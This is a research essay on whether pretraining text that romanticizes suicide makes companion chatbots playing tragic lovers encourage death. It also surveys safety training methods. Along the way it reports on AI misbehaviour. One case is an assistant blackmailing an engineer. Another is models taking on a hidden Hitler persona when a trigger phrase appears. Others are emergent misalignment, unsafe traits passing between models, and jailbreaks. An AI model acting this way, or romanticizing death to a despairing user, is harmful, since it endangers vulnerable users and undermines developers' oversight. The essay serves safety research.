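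A model may also recognize a famous character from a description that doesn't name them. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models about a hundred harmless facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog, and asked for the person's name. For most of the later part of its pretraining, the largest model named Hitler about 90% of the time. If someone creates a companion by describing a brooding foundling on the Yorkshire moors, the model may play Heathcliff, including his hope of rejoining Catherine in death.

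There are also good reasons for doubt. Lovers are far more common than AIs in human writing, and most of them survive. A model whose training text hardly mentions AI has little left to base an AI character on, but a model without *Tristan und Isolde* still has millions of other lovers to imitate. The amounts of text differ too. If one passage in 100,000 contains a romanticized death, a mix of 550 billion tokens has about 5.5 million tokens of them. Tice and colleagues added about a thousand times that much text about AI. (Anthropic's first batch of stories, at 14 million tokens, is closer in size, but it came after pretraining and was all on one theme.)

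The behavior also differs, because an assistant that blackmails an engineer has failed at the role its developer gave it, while a model voicing a tragic lover who speaks beautifully of death may be playing its role perfectly. If the model portrays him that way because the user or the description implied a tragedy, changing its general expectations about lovers might have little effect or might make him unconvincing. A multiple-choice test of an AI's decisions also can't predict how a character will talk after forty affectionate messages.

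The analogy seems strong enough to justify an experiment but not to replace one. It is strongest for characters whose descriptions leave the most for the model to fill in, and weakest for a character whose creator explicitly asked for a suicide pact.

### The missing experiment

The experiment needs at least three training mixes: one with everything, one that leaves out romanticized self-destruction, and one that leaves out an equal amount of neutral fiction instead. Without the third, researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from losing the trope or from losing some novels. A fourth mix, with extra copies of the romanticized stories, would show whether the test can detect their influence. These copies should be of human-written stories, since AI-written ones may influence a model more efficiently. Human-written villain narratives did not reliably make models misaligned.

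Readers could label a sample of texts using the "romance" and "reward" features of the coding scheme adapted from media guidelines, and a classifier trained on their labels could identify what to remove from the training data. *Madame Bovary* would stay in the data. Plot summaries, study guides and admiring essays about the removed works would also have to go, because a model can learn a character's behavior from them.

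Each removed text then needs a partner of the same length, period and type, with a similar amount of romance and sorrow. *Wuthering Heights* might be paired with *Jane Eyre*, another 1847 gothic love story by a Brontë sister, which ends in marriage. Even then, someone would have to decide how to handle the suicide of Rochester's first wife, which frees him to marry Jane. The same replacement text should fill the gaps in both mixes, so that all the models train on the same number of tokens.

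Models trained on different stories need identical post-training for a fair comparison, but even identical post-training could hide the stories' effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading runs, then on 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the practice examples with ones that favored saving money reduced this to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

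A few dozen tragic love stories among the post-training examples could therefore outweigh the novels' effect. Researchers should run post-training twice, once with its usual stories and once without any that romanticize death, and test every model before and after post-training. They would use the test with matched characters, such as the Verona and Regency lovers. Researchers can test a model that hasn't had post-training by presenting the conversation as a script for it to continue.

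Each mix also needs several training runs. Wen and colleagues found that some abilities appear and disappear during pretraining. On one simple arithmetic test, a model scored 81%, then zero slightly later, then 82% soon after. The same training on insecure code made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. A difference between one filtered model and one unfiltered model could easily be due to this kind of chance variation.

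Suppose that tragic lovers played by the ordinary model romanticize death unprompted in 2% of conversations, and those played by the filtered model in 1%. Suppose also that models trained in the same way typically differ from their average by half a percentage point. With 2,300 conversations per model, the standard error of the difference between two single models is about 0.8 points, so a true difference of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. With five models per mix, the standard error falls to about 0.35 points, and a one-point difference is nearly three times that.

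Tice and colleagues estimate that training a model of their size from scratch costs about $35,000, or 20,000 hours of processor time. Training four mixes five times each would cost about $700,000, plus the cost of the second version of post-training. Changing only the last tenth of training would be much cheaper, but it suits the mix with extra stories better than the filtered one, since leaving *Romeo and Juliet* out of the final stage won't undo earlier training on it.

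The possible results have quite different meanings. In the table, "the trope" means romanticized self-destruction that a tragic lover introduces without prompting.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The trope becomes rarer only without the romanticized stories, and stays rarer after post-training | The stories cause part of the behavior, and changing them could help |
| It becomes equally rare without the neutral fiction | The model has lost some of its ability to write romance or fiction; the tragic deaths have no special influence |
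| It becomes rarer at first, but post-training removes the difference | Post-training supplies the trope again or overrides pretraining; developers should examine the stories used there |
| Removing the stories changes nothing, but adding more makes the trope commoner | Stories can teach the trope, but the filter missed too many, or other texts such as obituaries and songs are enough |
| Neither removing nor adding stories changes anything | At this scale pretraining stories matter little, and the user, the character description or later training is a likelier source |
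| The trope becomes commoner without the stories | Post-training may need earlier examples to work on, as with the bad-AI model |

If none of the models ever produces the trope, including those trained on extra stories, the experiment can't show whether the stories have an effect. The models may be too small, or the user's messages too bland. A larger model, or a description that hints at a tragedy, might produce the trope.

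Researchers should score a model's replies to a despairing user separately from how often it brings up death, because filtering could improve one and worsen the other. A model trained without stories that romanticize self-destruction might never bring up death, yet miss a hint like Sewell Setzer's about coming home. The tests should therefore include indirect messages as well as plain ones, and count how often each model recognizes what the user means.

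## Experiments that filter the training text

The missing experiment would need a filter that recognizes romanticized self-destruction, and no study found so far has built one. Developers already filter training text for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training, and leaves detecting individual harms to future versions. The most careful experiments have removed technical knowledge, such as medicine and dangerous biology, with considerable success. That success may not carry over to romanticized self-destruction, because a model needs specific facts to answer a question about viruses but may need very little to promise a grieving woman that she will see her lover again.

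### What a filter does to a novel

A hypothetical thirty-chapter novel follows a family that runs a ferry. In chapter 19 the elder daughter and a man she can't marry choose to die together, and the narrator describes it as their wedding. In chapter 20 her sister finds the empty room. In chapter 24 the sister joins a support group for people bereaved by suicide.

The simplest filter is a word list, which removes any document that contains a forbidden term or, in some versions, several. Chapter 19 never uses the word "suicide", which lovers in novels seldom say, but chapter 24, with the support group, uses it nine times. The list therefore deletes the whole novel because of chapter 24, and would have kept it if the author had left that chapter out.

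A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to score how closely a text resembles the target. It could recognize chapter 19 even if the chapter contains no forbidden word. If it gives the whole novel one score, though, the other 29 chapters may keep that score too low to flag, and a developer who makes the classifier more sensitive loses all 30 chapters. Scoring each chapter separately helps, but then the classifier can't take into account that chapter 20 undercuts the romance of chapter 19. Classifiers also raise a political worry. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that classifiers can remove viewpoints as well as facts, and the belief that a death can be beautiful is partly a viewpoint.

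Token-level filtering targets single words or passages and keeps the rest of the text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested two versions. Loss masking leaves the marked passage in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the passage.

With loss masking, the model would still use chapter 19 as context for predicting chapter 20. If chapter 19 were removed, the text would jump to a sister mourning someone who was alive a page earlier. A good model would probably infer the death, since readers of novels often infer missing events. It would then learn that lovers in this position die, but not from a passage that makes the death beautiful. The developer may want exactly that, but nobody has tried it on fiction.

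### How much of the removed text would be the target

Suppose that 0.5% of documents romanticize self-destruction, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. In a collection of 100,000 documents, the classifier would catch 450 of the 500 that romanticize self-destruction and wrongly flag 1,990 of the other 99,500. If the developer removed all 2,440 flagged documents, only about 18% of them would be documents that romanticize self-destruction.

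The result depends heavily on how common the target text is and how often the classifier flags other text by mistake. The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured the true ones.

| Targets in the collection | Targets caught | Other documents wrongly flagged | Share of removed documents that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.2% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.1% | 75% |
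| 0.001% | 90% | 2% | 0.045% |
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 83% |

If only one document in 100,000 is a target, the same classifier removes more than 2,000 innocent documents for each one it catches.

The false alarms would be the documents that most resemble the target: accounts by people who survived a suicide attempt, prevention leaflets, novels like *Madame Bovary*, and criticism such as the 1861 essay that attacks *Werther* but quotes his farewell letter at length. If 1,000 of the 100,000 documents were survivors' accounts or prevention material, the classifier could flag half of them and still have an overall false alarm rate of 2%. *Romeo and Juliet* would count as a correct removal, but few developers want a model that doesn't know the play.

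The filter would also remove other fiction. If creative writing makes up about 1.9% of web documents, as *Organize the Web* suggests, the collection has roughly 1,900 pieces of it. If half of the 2,440 removed documents were stories, the filter would have deleted almost two-thirds of the collection's creative writing to remove a few hundred romanticized deaths.

The 50 targets that the classifier missed would probably be the gently worded ones, such as a page on Isolde's rapture or a story about uploading one's mind. The model could therefore lose much of the plain language about suicide but keep the euphemisms. That would be a very bad combination for a companion chatbot, which has to understand that "coming home" can mean suicide.

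No audit found so far has checked how filters affect writing about suicide. The closest evidence concerns other people who write about their own lives. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined how four common filters treat web sentences that mention gender or place of origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms that ignores context flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't a general error rate. Survivors of suicide attempts also have to use the words on the list to describe what happened to them.

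### Removing technical knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology related to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a word list to flag documents with two or more suspicious terms, about 8% of the collection. The stricter filter deleted all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept many of them, which reduced the share of that stage's text deleted from 9% to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

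On one version of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing information alone explains this resistance.)

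Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed medical tokens from the training text, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened it much less, to the level of an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Models trained on text filtered by either method scored around chance on two medical exams and lost little ability in other subjects, though token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

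Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers added random errors to its decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Making a classifier flag more text can compensate, because a large enough model can still learn the wanted material from the remaining text, but the model then performs somewhat worse in general. For romance, it would get worse at the love stories most similar to those the filter is meant to remove.

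A filtered model can also relearn quickly. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after only 100,000 tokens of further training, about the length of a short novel. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* was 300 million tokens, but the studies used different models and measures, and predicting medical prose is easier than answering hard questions about biology. Speaking like a doomed lover is probably closer to predicting prose than to answering such questions, so a company that trained a filtered model on a single tragic novel might undo much of the filtering.

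### Is a plot more like a fact or a disposition?

O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to work for everything a developer might want to remove. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and these weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

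Tice and colleagues used the same unfiltered model as their baseline and removed a similar share of documents, in their case documents about AI. Their filter made misaligned choices less common but still far from rare, so it changed the model's disposition much less completely than the other filter removed knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the text that remains after filtering. A model trained without medical text has rarely seen the word "catheter", so it can easily learn to treat medical questions as unfamiliar and refuse them. Removing toxic text leaves the same words in the training data, used in harmless contexts. Rathi and Radford suggest that their results probably extend to character traits and to stories about misbehaving AIs, but they didn't test this.

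Like a fact, the trope of lovers reunited in death has definite content: two people can't be together, they die, and death unites them. But its parts also appear separately in many other texts. Ordinary romances have lovers who can't bear to be apart, and obituaries have widows who have rejoined their husbands. A model that had never read a tragic romance could combine these ideas, much as people presumably did before anyone wrote one down. The trope would therefore be harder to remove than virology, but perhaps easier than rudeness, since fewer texts contain the complete pattern.

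A filter also can't remove information that is given in the conversation. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A companion chatbot trained on filtered text would presumably use an explicit character profile like Osamu Dazai's just as well.

Filtering may also fall short when companies train companions on conversations written by another model. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student model learned from 1,200 examples produced by a teacher that preferred destructive computer commands. The researchers had already filtered out destructive examples by keyword, and an AI check of the rest found only one more to remove. The student still picked up the preference, showing it at an average rate of 41.8%, compared with 35.5% without the extra check. Results varied widely across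 three training runs, so the increase means little, but the extra filter hadn't solved the problem. If a preference for doomed love can spread in the same way, deleting every death from the teacher's conversations might not stop it. Nothing suggests that human-written novels pass on traits this way.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give another reason to think filtering could backfire. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering their internal activity away from toxicity. The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts, from 0 to 100.

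| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any correction, the model trained with 4chan text behaved worse than the model trained without it, but it behaved better after every type of correction. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model, while weak steering had almost no effect on prediction. Once 4chan text exceeded about 10% of the training data, adding more began to make the steered models worse again.

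Li and colleagues think this happens because a model has more concepts to represent than separate directions to store them in. Rare concepts share directions with others, so suppressing one disturbs the others. Training on plenty of abusive text gives toxicity a more distinct direction, which makes it easier to detect and suppress.

If romanticized death works the same way, a developer may want the model to represent it clearly, so that the developer could weaken it when a user seems to be in despair and leave it unchanged for the novelist writing Adrian. A model trained without such stories might have no clear direction to weaken. Li and colleagues name role-play as an area where leaving out text could have unintended consequences, though they didn't test it.

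However, a tenth of the training text is twenty times the 0.5% in the classifier example and far more than tragic romance could plausibly supply. The experiment shows that adding a lot of toxic text to a nearly clean collection can help, but not that deleting a small amount does harm. Developers also want to suppress toxicity almost everywhere, whereas a lover's death is sometimes the right ending for a story.

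### What a model loses with its novels

No study found so far has removed tragic fiction while keeping other fiction, but several have varied how much of the training text was books or novels. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, worked with the National Library of Norway to find out how much publishers' books and newspapers were worth to AI developers. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters without this material, then trained copies of it further on different parts of the material. Nonfiction books raised the average score by 3.2% and newspapers by 6.4%. Fiction, which came to 5.3 billion words, lowered it by 1.4%.

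The study doesn't establish that developers can do without novels, because its tests covered skills such as translation, summarizing and answering quiz questions, and none asked for a story. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, and the researchers call for new tests of creative writing and understanding of plot. They also added the novels to a model that had already trained on older, public-domain books, so the study can't show what a model without any novels would be like.

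Roland and So come closer to that, although their BERT models are small and old. They trained two versions on 2 billion words each, replacing a quarter of one version's Wikipedia text with novels. The version with novels correctly guessed 66% of hidden words in unfamiliar fiction, and the other 54%. It scored only two percentage points lower on Wikipedia, and even there it was better at words such as "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could". When the models generated sentences, about half of those from the novel-trained version included dialogue, while the other wrote about elections and ice hockey. Removing fiction would therefore seem to damage a model's understanding of what people say to each other and what they want, which an AI companion needs to notice despair as well as to role-play romance.

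Newer work on larger models also suggests that discarding books can make a model worse. In *Stacked from One* (2026), models that went without Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books, during continued training were worse at predicting text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computing power, models do best with no quality filter, because large models can learn from good text without much harm from low-quality text. Neither paper measured safety, so they don't show that a model can train on romanticized deaths without picking up the trope. But they make it harder to argue that a filter is worth using because it will improve the model in other ways.

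### When to try it, and how to tell that it failed

Filtering is most promising for the small collections that a company adds late in training. Suppose a company has 10,000 romantic conversations for training a companion, and a tenth of them make death attractive. The classifier whose flags were correct 18% of the time on the web would be correct 83% of the time here. It would flag 1,080 conversations, few enough for people to read them all and restore the ones in which a character talks someone out of dying. These late texts also seem to have an outsized influence on a model.

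Even here, the classifier would miss 100 conversations, and that may be enough to teach a model the trope. Paulo and colleagues found that training on 5% of their bad advice, about 300 examples, made a model roughly as misaligned as training on all of it. Their examples had no good advice mixed in, so the missed conversations might have less effect when mixed with other training text. The company should still have people read a sample of what the classifier let through.

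The case for filtering all pretraining text is much weaker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, because none of them benefits from having it. But developers do benefit from training on novels like *Wuthering Heights*, which a filter for romanticized self-destruction could remove. A developer who is about to train a new model anyway could try a cautious filter, like the one in the table that catches 60% of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Otherwise, the main reason to filter pretraining text is to learn whether filtering works.

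The least expensive check is to have people read samples of the removed and kept text before any training, and calculate separate error rates for survivors' accounts, prevention material, criticism and fiction. If the filter removes a large share of the survivors' accounts and prevention material, or keeps most of the gentler death scenes, there is little point in training a model on the filtered text.

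Comparing the filtered model with one whose training text had the same amount of ordinary fiction removed would show whether the filter had worked. Researchers should then train the filtered model on one tragic novel and see whether the trope comes back. This second test matters most for companies that build AI companions on another developer's model, since they are likely to train it further on romance.

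The filter also fails if safety training improves the filtered model less than an unfiltered one, or if the filtered model recognizes fewer hints like Sewell Setzer's. A companion built on that model would be more dangerous, even if the lovers it plays never brought up death first.

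## Experiments that keep the text and change its context

In contextual training, a developer keeps tragic scenes and changes what the model learns from them by adding labels, commentary, instructions or further examples to the text. The model still trains on stories about doomed lovers, so it may lose less of its ability to write them than if the scenes were deleted.

Suppose that chapter 19 of the ferry family's novel includes this passage:

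> "Where we're going," said Willem, "nobody will ask whose daughter you are." Hanna put on her grandmother's ring. By morning they were man and wife, in the only way the town had left them.

A developer could change its context in four ways:

- Label it. Before pretraining, the developer puts a marker meaning "romanticized death" in front of the passage and a marker meaning "ordinary text" in front of most others.
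- Add commentary or rewrite it. A comment might point out that Willem calls this a wedding because he can't bear to call it a death, and that Hanna's sister would have hidden them both. A rewrite might turn the passage into a class discussion of why the chapter makes two deaths look like a victory.
- Explain it with an instruction. During fine-tuning, a short later stage of training, the passage serves as the model's reply to a request for a love scene. The developer adds "You make dying for love sound beautiful" to the request, and leaves that sentence out when people use the product.
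- Add a role-play in which the model stops being Willem. The user, who has been playing Hanna, writes that she means herself now and doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. The model drops the character, asks whether she is safe, and helps her reach someone.

### Labels

Ordinary pretraining makes each document more probable. Label-conditioned training makes each document more probable given its label, by looking for the parameters that maximize

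sum over all documents of log P(text | label)

When people use the model, the developer supplies the safe label, and the model generates from

P(next words | conversation, label = safe)

The model has still learned how Willem talks, but it associates that way of talking with the other label. A company could in principle switch to that label for a novelist.

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 with two labels, one for good text and one for bad. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) say the method reduced undesirable output, even under prompts meant to provoke it, while preserving the model's other abilities.

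They also explain why context can undermine control. A model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit without source labels has to infer which source it is continuing, just as the model in the story mixture has to infer the story. Whoever writes the text controls that inference, and a few Reddit-like sentences can put the model into a "Reddit mode".

A role-play request could bring back the guess that the label is supposed to replace. During training, long gothic courtships that end like Willem's appeared almost entirely under the romantic label. If the safe label is only a marker at the start of the conversation, the model may treat it as one piece of evidence among many. Suppose the marker sets the odds of the romantic label at 1 to 1,000 and each turn of courtship doubles them. After ten turns the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, slightly better than even. A model that had learned the formula perfectly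 would still follow the safe label, but a real model might not, because its training included few examples of such scenes continuing safely.

Castillo and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the labels their own part of the network, which the conversation can't alter. Their model has 3 billion parameters and 844 labels, each describing a feature of the text to come. They also spliced documents together during training, so that earlier text was often a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels. The labels steered it more strongly than prompts or changes to internal activity steered comparable models, and they still worked against prompts written to counteract them.

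However, when nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them from the text so far, so a tragic conversation could still lead it to predict tragic labels. The company would have to set the relevant label for a user in danger and let the model predict it for a novelist, which requires telling the two users apart.

### Rewriting and commentary

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had another model rewrite the text that scored from 1 to 3 so that it explained the dangers. They turned the worst text into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. After pretraining, all of them had the same kind of safety training,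 followed by some training on math problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning labels | 8.4% |

The second row is further evidence that filtering can backfire. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest text hadn't seen enough harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

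The warning label was a marker scattered through harmful passages, at 5% of positions. It also made possible a method called Safe Beam Search, in which the model keeps several possible continuations as it writes and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half where the marker is most likely, then chooses among the rest as usual. If Willem were about to call death a wedding, the marker should become more likely, and the search would favor a different line.

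Labels seem to work best when added early in training. Harmful requests succeeded about 30% of the time when the researchers added labels only in fine-tuning, but about 8% of the time when the labels were present throughout pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly reports that models using Safe Beam Search were safest when the interventions began at the start of pretraining.

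Rewriting is a poor fit for novels. Maini and colleagues wanted every rewritten sentence to be safe when read on its own. In their example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation between a parent and a child, which is a reasonable way to keep a historical fact. Willem's line couldn't pass that test without becoming a different line. The researchers checked that the models kept their general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, but didn't test whether they could still write a story.

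In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, leaving the original text unchanged. They chose all the documents that a classifier labeled harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. An AI wrote the reflections according to a constitution for the assistant, similar in purpose to Claude's. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text.

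The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. One version's training data included the reflections from the start, one included them only near the end, and another had harmful documents filtered out instead. All had the same post-training. The model with reflections from the start followed the constitution more closely than the filtered model and made fewer misaligned choices in moral dilemmas that the reflections hadn't covered. Adding the reflections late didn't improve choices in those dilemmas, although it did more to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The advantage of starting early in the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

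Commentary did better than filtering in a direct comparison, and its design might also help to protect fiction. Each reflection follows a marker for the assistant that the researchers didn't train the model to produce, so the model shouldn't learn to interrupt a love scene with a moral.

But each reflection draws only on the text before it, so a comment on Hanna's death couldn't mention that her sister finds the empty room in the next chapter. The benefits also shrank when post-training didn't connect the assistant to the voice in the reflections. Because Willem isn't the assistant, a model could learn that the assistant disapproves of his plan and still have Willem propose it.

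### Inoculation prompting

Changing an instruction takes much less work than changing pretraining. In October 2025, two groups published a method for doing this, called inoculation prompting. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples that contain an unwanted behavior, with an instruction asking for that behavior, then removes the instruction after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was attached during training, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly reduced emergent misalignment from three training sets, including one of insecure code.

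Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior more likely before training, so training changes the model less in general. When the model chooses between a few fixed replies, for example, training raises the score of the reply in the example by an amount proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that reply. If Willem's speech has a probability of 0.1% without the instruction, 1 − P is 0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 80%, 1 − P is only 0.2, and this smaller increase applies when the instruction is present.

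A further experiment supports this account. The researchers first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, then used "You are Bob" as the inoculation. It worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. A similar attempt with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. So "You are Heathcliff" might work as an inoculation for a set of tragic romances, if the model already knows how Heathcliff talks about death.

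The instruction can work even when only some of the training examples include it. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French. The company with 10,000 romantic conversations could add an instruction to the thousand that make death attractive and train on the rest as usual.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of unwanted behavior. The closest to fiction was abuse in persuasive replies to Reddit posts, because the researchers wanted to remove the abuse and keep the persuasion. Four of the five instructions reduced the abuse, and persuasiveness rose slightly. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally worked better, so developers can compare instructions this way before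 choosing one.

But the wording can matter a lot. In a test of whether the model would agree with users' wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

### When the behavior comes back

Inoculation ties a behavior to an instruction, so a similar instruction may bring the behavior back. This is a serious problem for companion chatbots, because nearly every conversation starts with an instruction to play a character.

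In the most relevant experiment, from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favorite composer, without naming him. Each training question also asked for an unusual answer format. When later questions used that format, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, nine of them almost never gave this answer.

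Those nine models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time when the original instruction was restored. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also led some models to claim this in up to 90% of answers, though others never did. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could have this effect. If the same happened with Willem's speech, a company could test its model without a character description, see no romanticized deaths, and release a companion that produces them when a user asks it to be charming.

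That experiment may be close to a worst case. When the instruction was instead to give answers a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, the character returned only under very similar wording. In another test, training GPT-4.1 on its own replies also helped, and misaligned answers appeared only under the exact training instruction. This didn't help every model. Including written-out reasoning in the training examples reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

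Role-play may be hard to avoid when choosing an instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that ordinary instructions often failed to draw out bad behavior, probably because the model refused. The best of ten alternatives told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". If drawing out the behavior requires a role-play instruction, users may later type that same instruction.

Inoculation can also make a model more likely to comply with bad requests, as Wichers and colleagues saw in two of their six models. An inoculated model might therefore be more likely than an ordinary one to play a lover with a death wish when a user explicitly asks for it.

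In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid accidental triggers by inventing a word that no user would type. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave in a special mode named by that word. Then they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with an instruction saying it was in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same instruction but not trained on the documents.

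Some of the advice was in verse or Shakespearean English, and the model used those styles in other conversations, but much of the bad advice did not carry over. This is encouraging if the goal is a model that can write like Willem without reaching his conclusion. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced the risky advice further and preserved the verse better.

The invented word didn't confine the behavior either. When the researchers told the model it was in "simulation mode", a phrase that could easily appear in a role-play, the rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 43%. Adding more documents eventually raised the rate too, from 26% with 300 million tokens to 38% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that after enough examples the model retains the misbehavior better than the condition attached to it. A developer who adds a warning to every tragic scene might have the same problem.

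Two later studies offer partial help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the training also includes prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behavior, and some that negate the inoculation prompt. Leaving out the negations increased leakage on average across six setups. For Willem, this would mean adding scenes in which the instruction is not to glorify death and the lovers find a way to live.

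*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives developers a way to look for prompts that bring a behavior back. These prompts put the model into internal states similar to those of its inoculated training, and that similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording did. A company could use this measure to check its most popular character descriptions before release. The study covered only two behaviors in one family of models, and the link is a correlation.

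### Leaving the character

Training a model to leave the character is meant to let Willem romanticize death in a story but make him stop when the user is in danger. This directly addresses the two cases that look identical on the screen, but it only works if the model can tell them apart.

If the model dropped the character in every training example, it would probably learn to do so whenever a scene turned dark, so the examples should come in pairs. In one, the user has said she is drafting chapter 19, and when Hanna says she is tired of living, Willem answers as Willem. In the other, the same sentence follows a week of messages about the user's own sleepless nights, and the model stops playing Willem. Some examples should be ambiguous, with the model briefly stepping out of character to ask whether the user means herself. The question would interrupt a novelist for one message, but that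 is much better than missing someone like Sewell Setzer.

The examples also have to show what happens after the model breaks character. The story resumed after each of Gemini's reminders to Jonathan Gavalas. When the model stops playing Willem, a user may beg for him back or promise that she was only acting. The examples need to train the model to stay out of the role kindly, since a cold refusal could feel like abandonment by the one character she trusts.

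None of the experiments described above trained a model to do this. The closest examples are the refusal conversations that Maini and colleagues wrote, in which they often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as student and teacher. This training data at least includes people other than an AI assistant declining harmful requests. But those people didn't have to step out of a love story to decline, and refusing a request is easier than recognizing despair that someone expresses in character.

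### Holding the model near the Assistant

A developer can also measure how far a model has moved from its default character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the models' internal activity for each role and for the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the Assistant. Projecting a reply's internal activity onto this axis gives a number that falls as the model moves away from the Assistant.

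The consultant and reviewer roles are close to the Assistant. On a closely related measure, the ghost was among the five roles farthest from the Assistant for Llama 3.3, and the romantic was among the five farthest for Gemma 2, so Adrian the ghost starts far from it.

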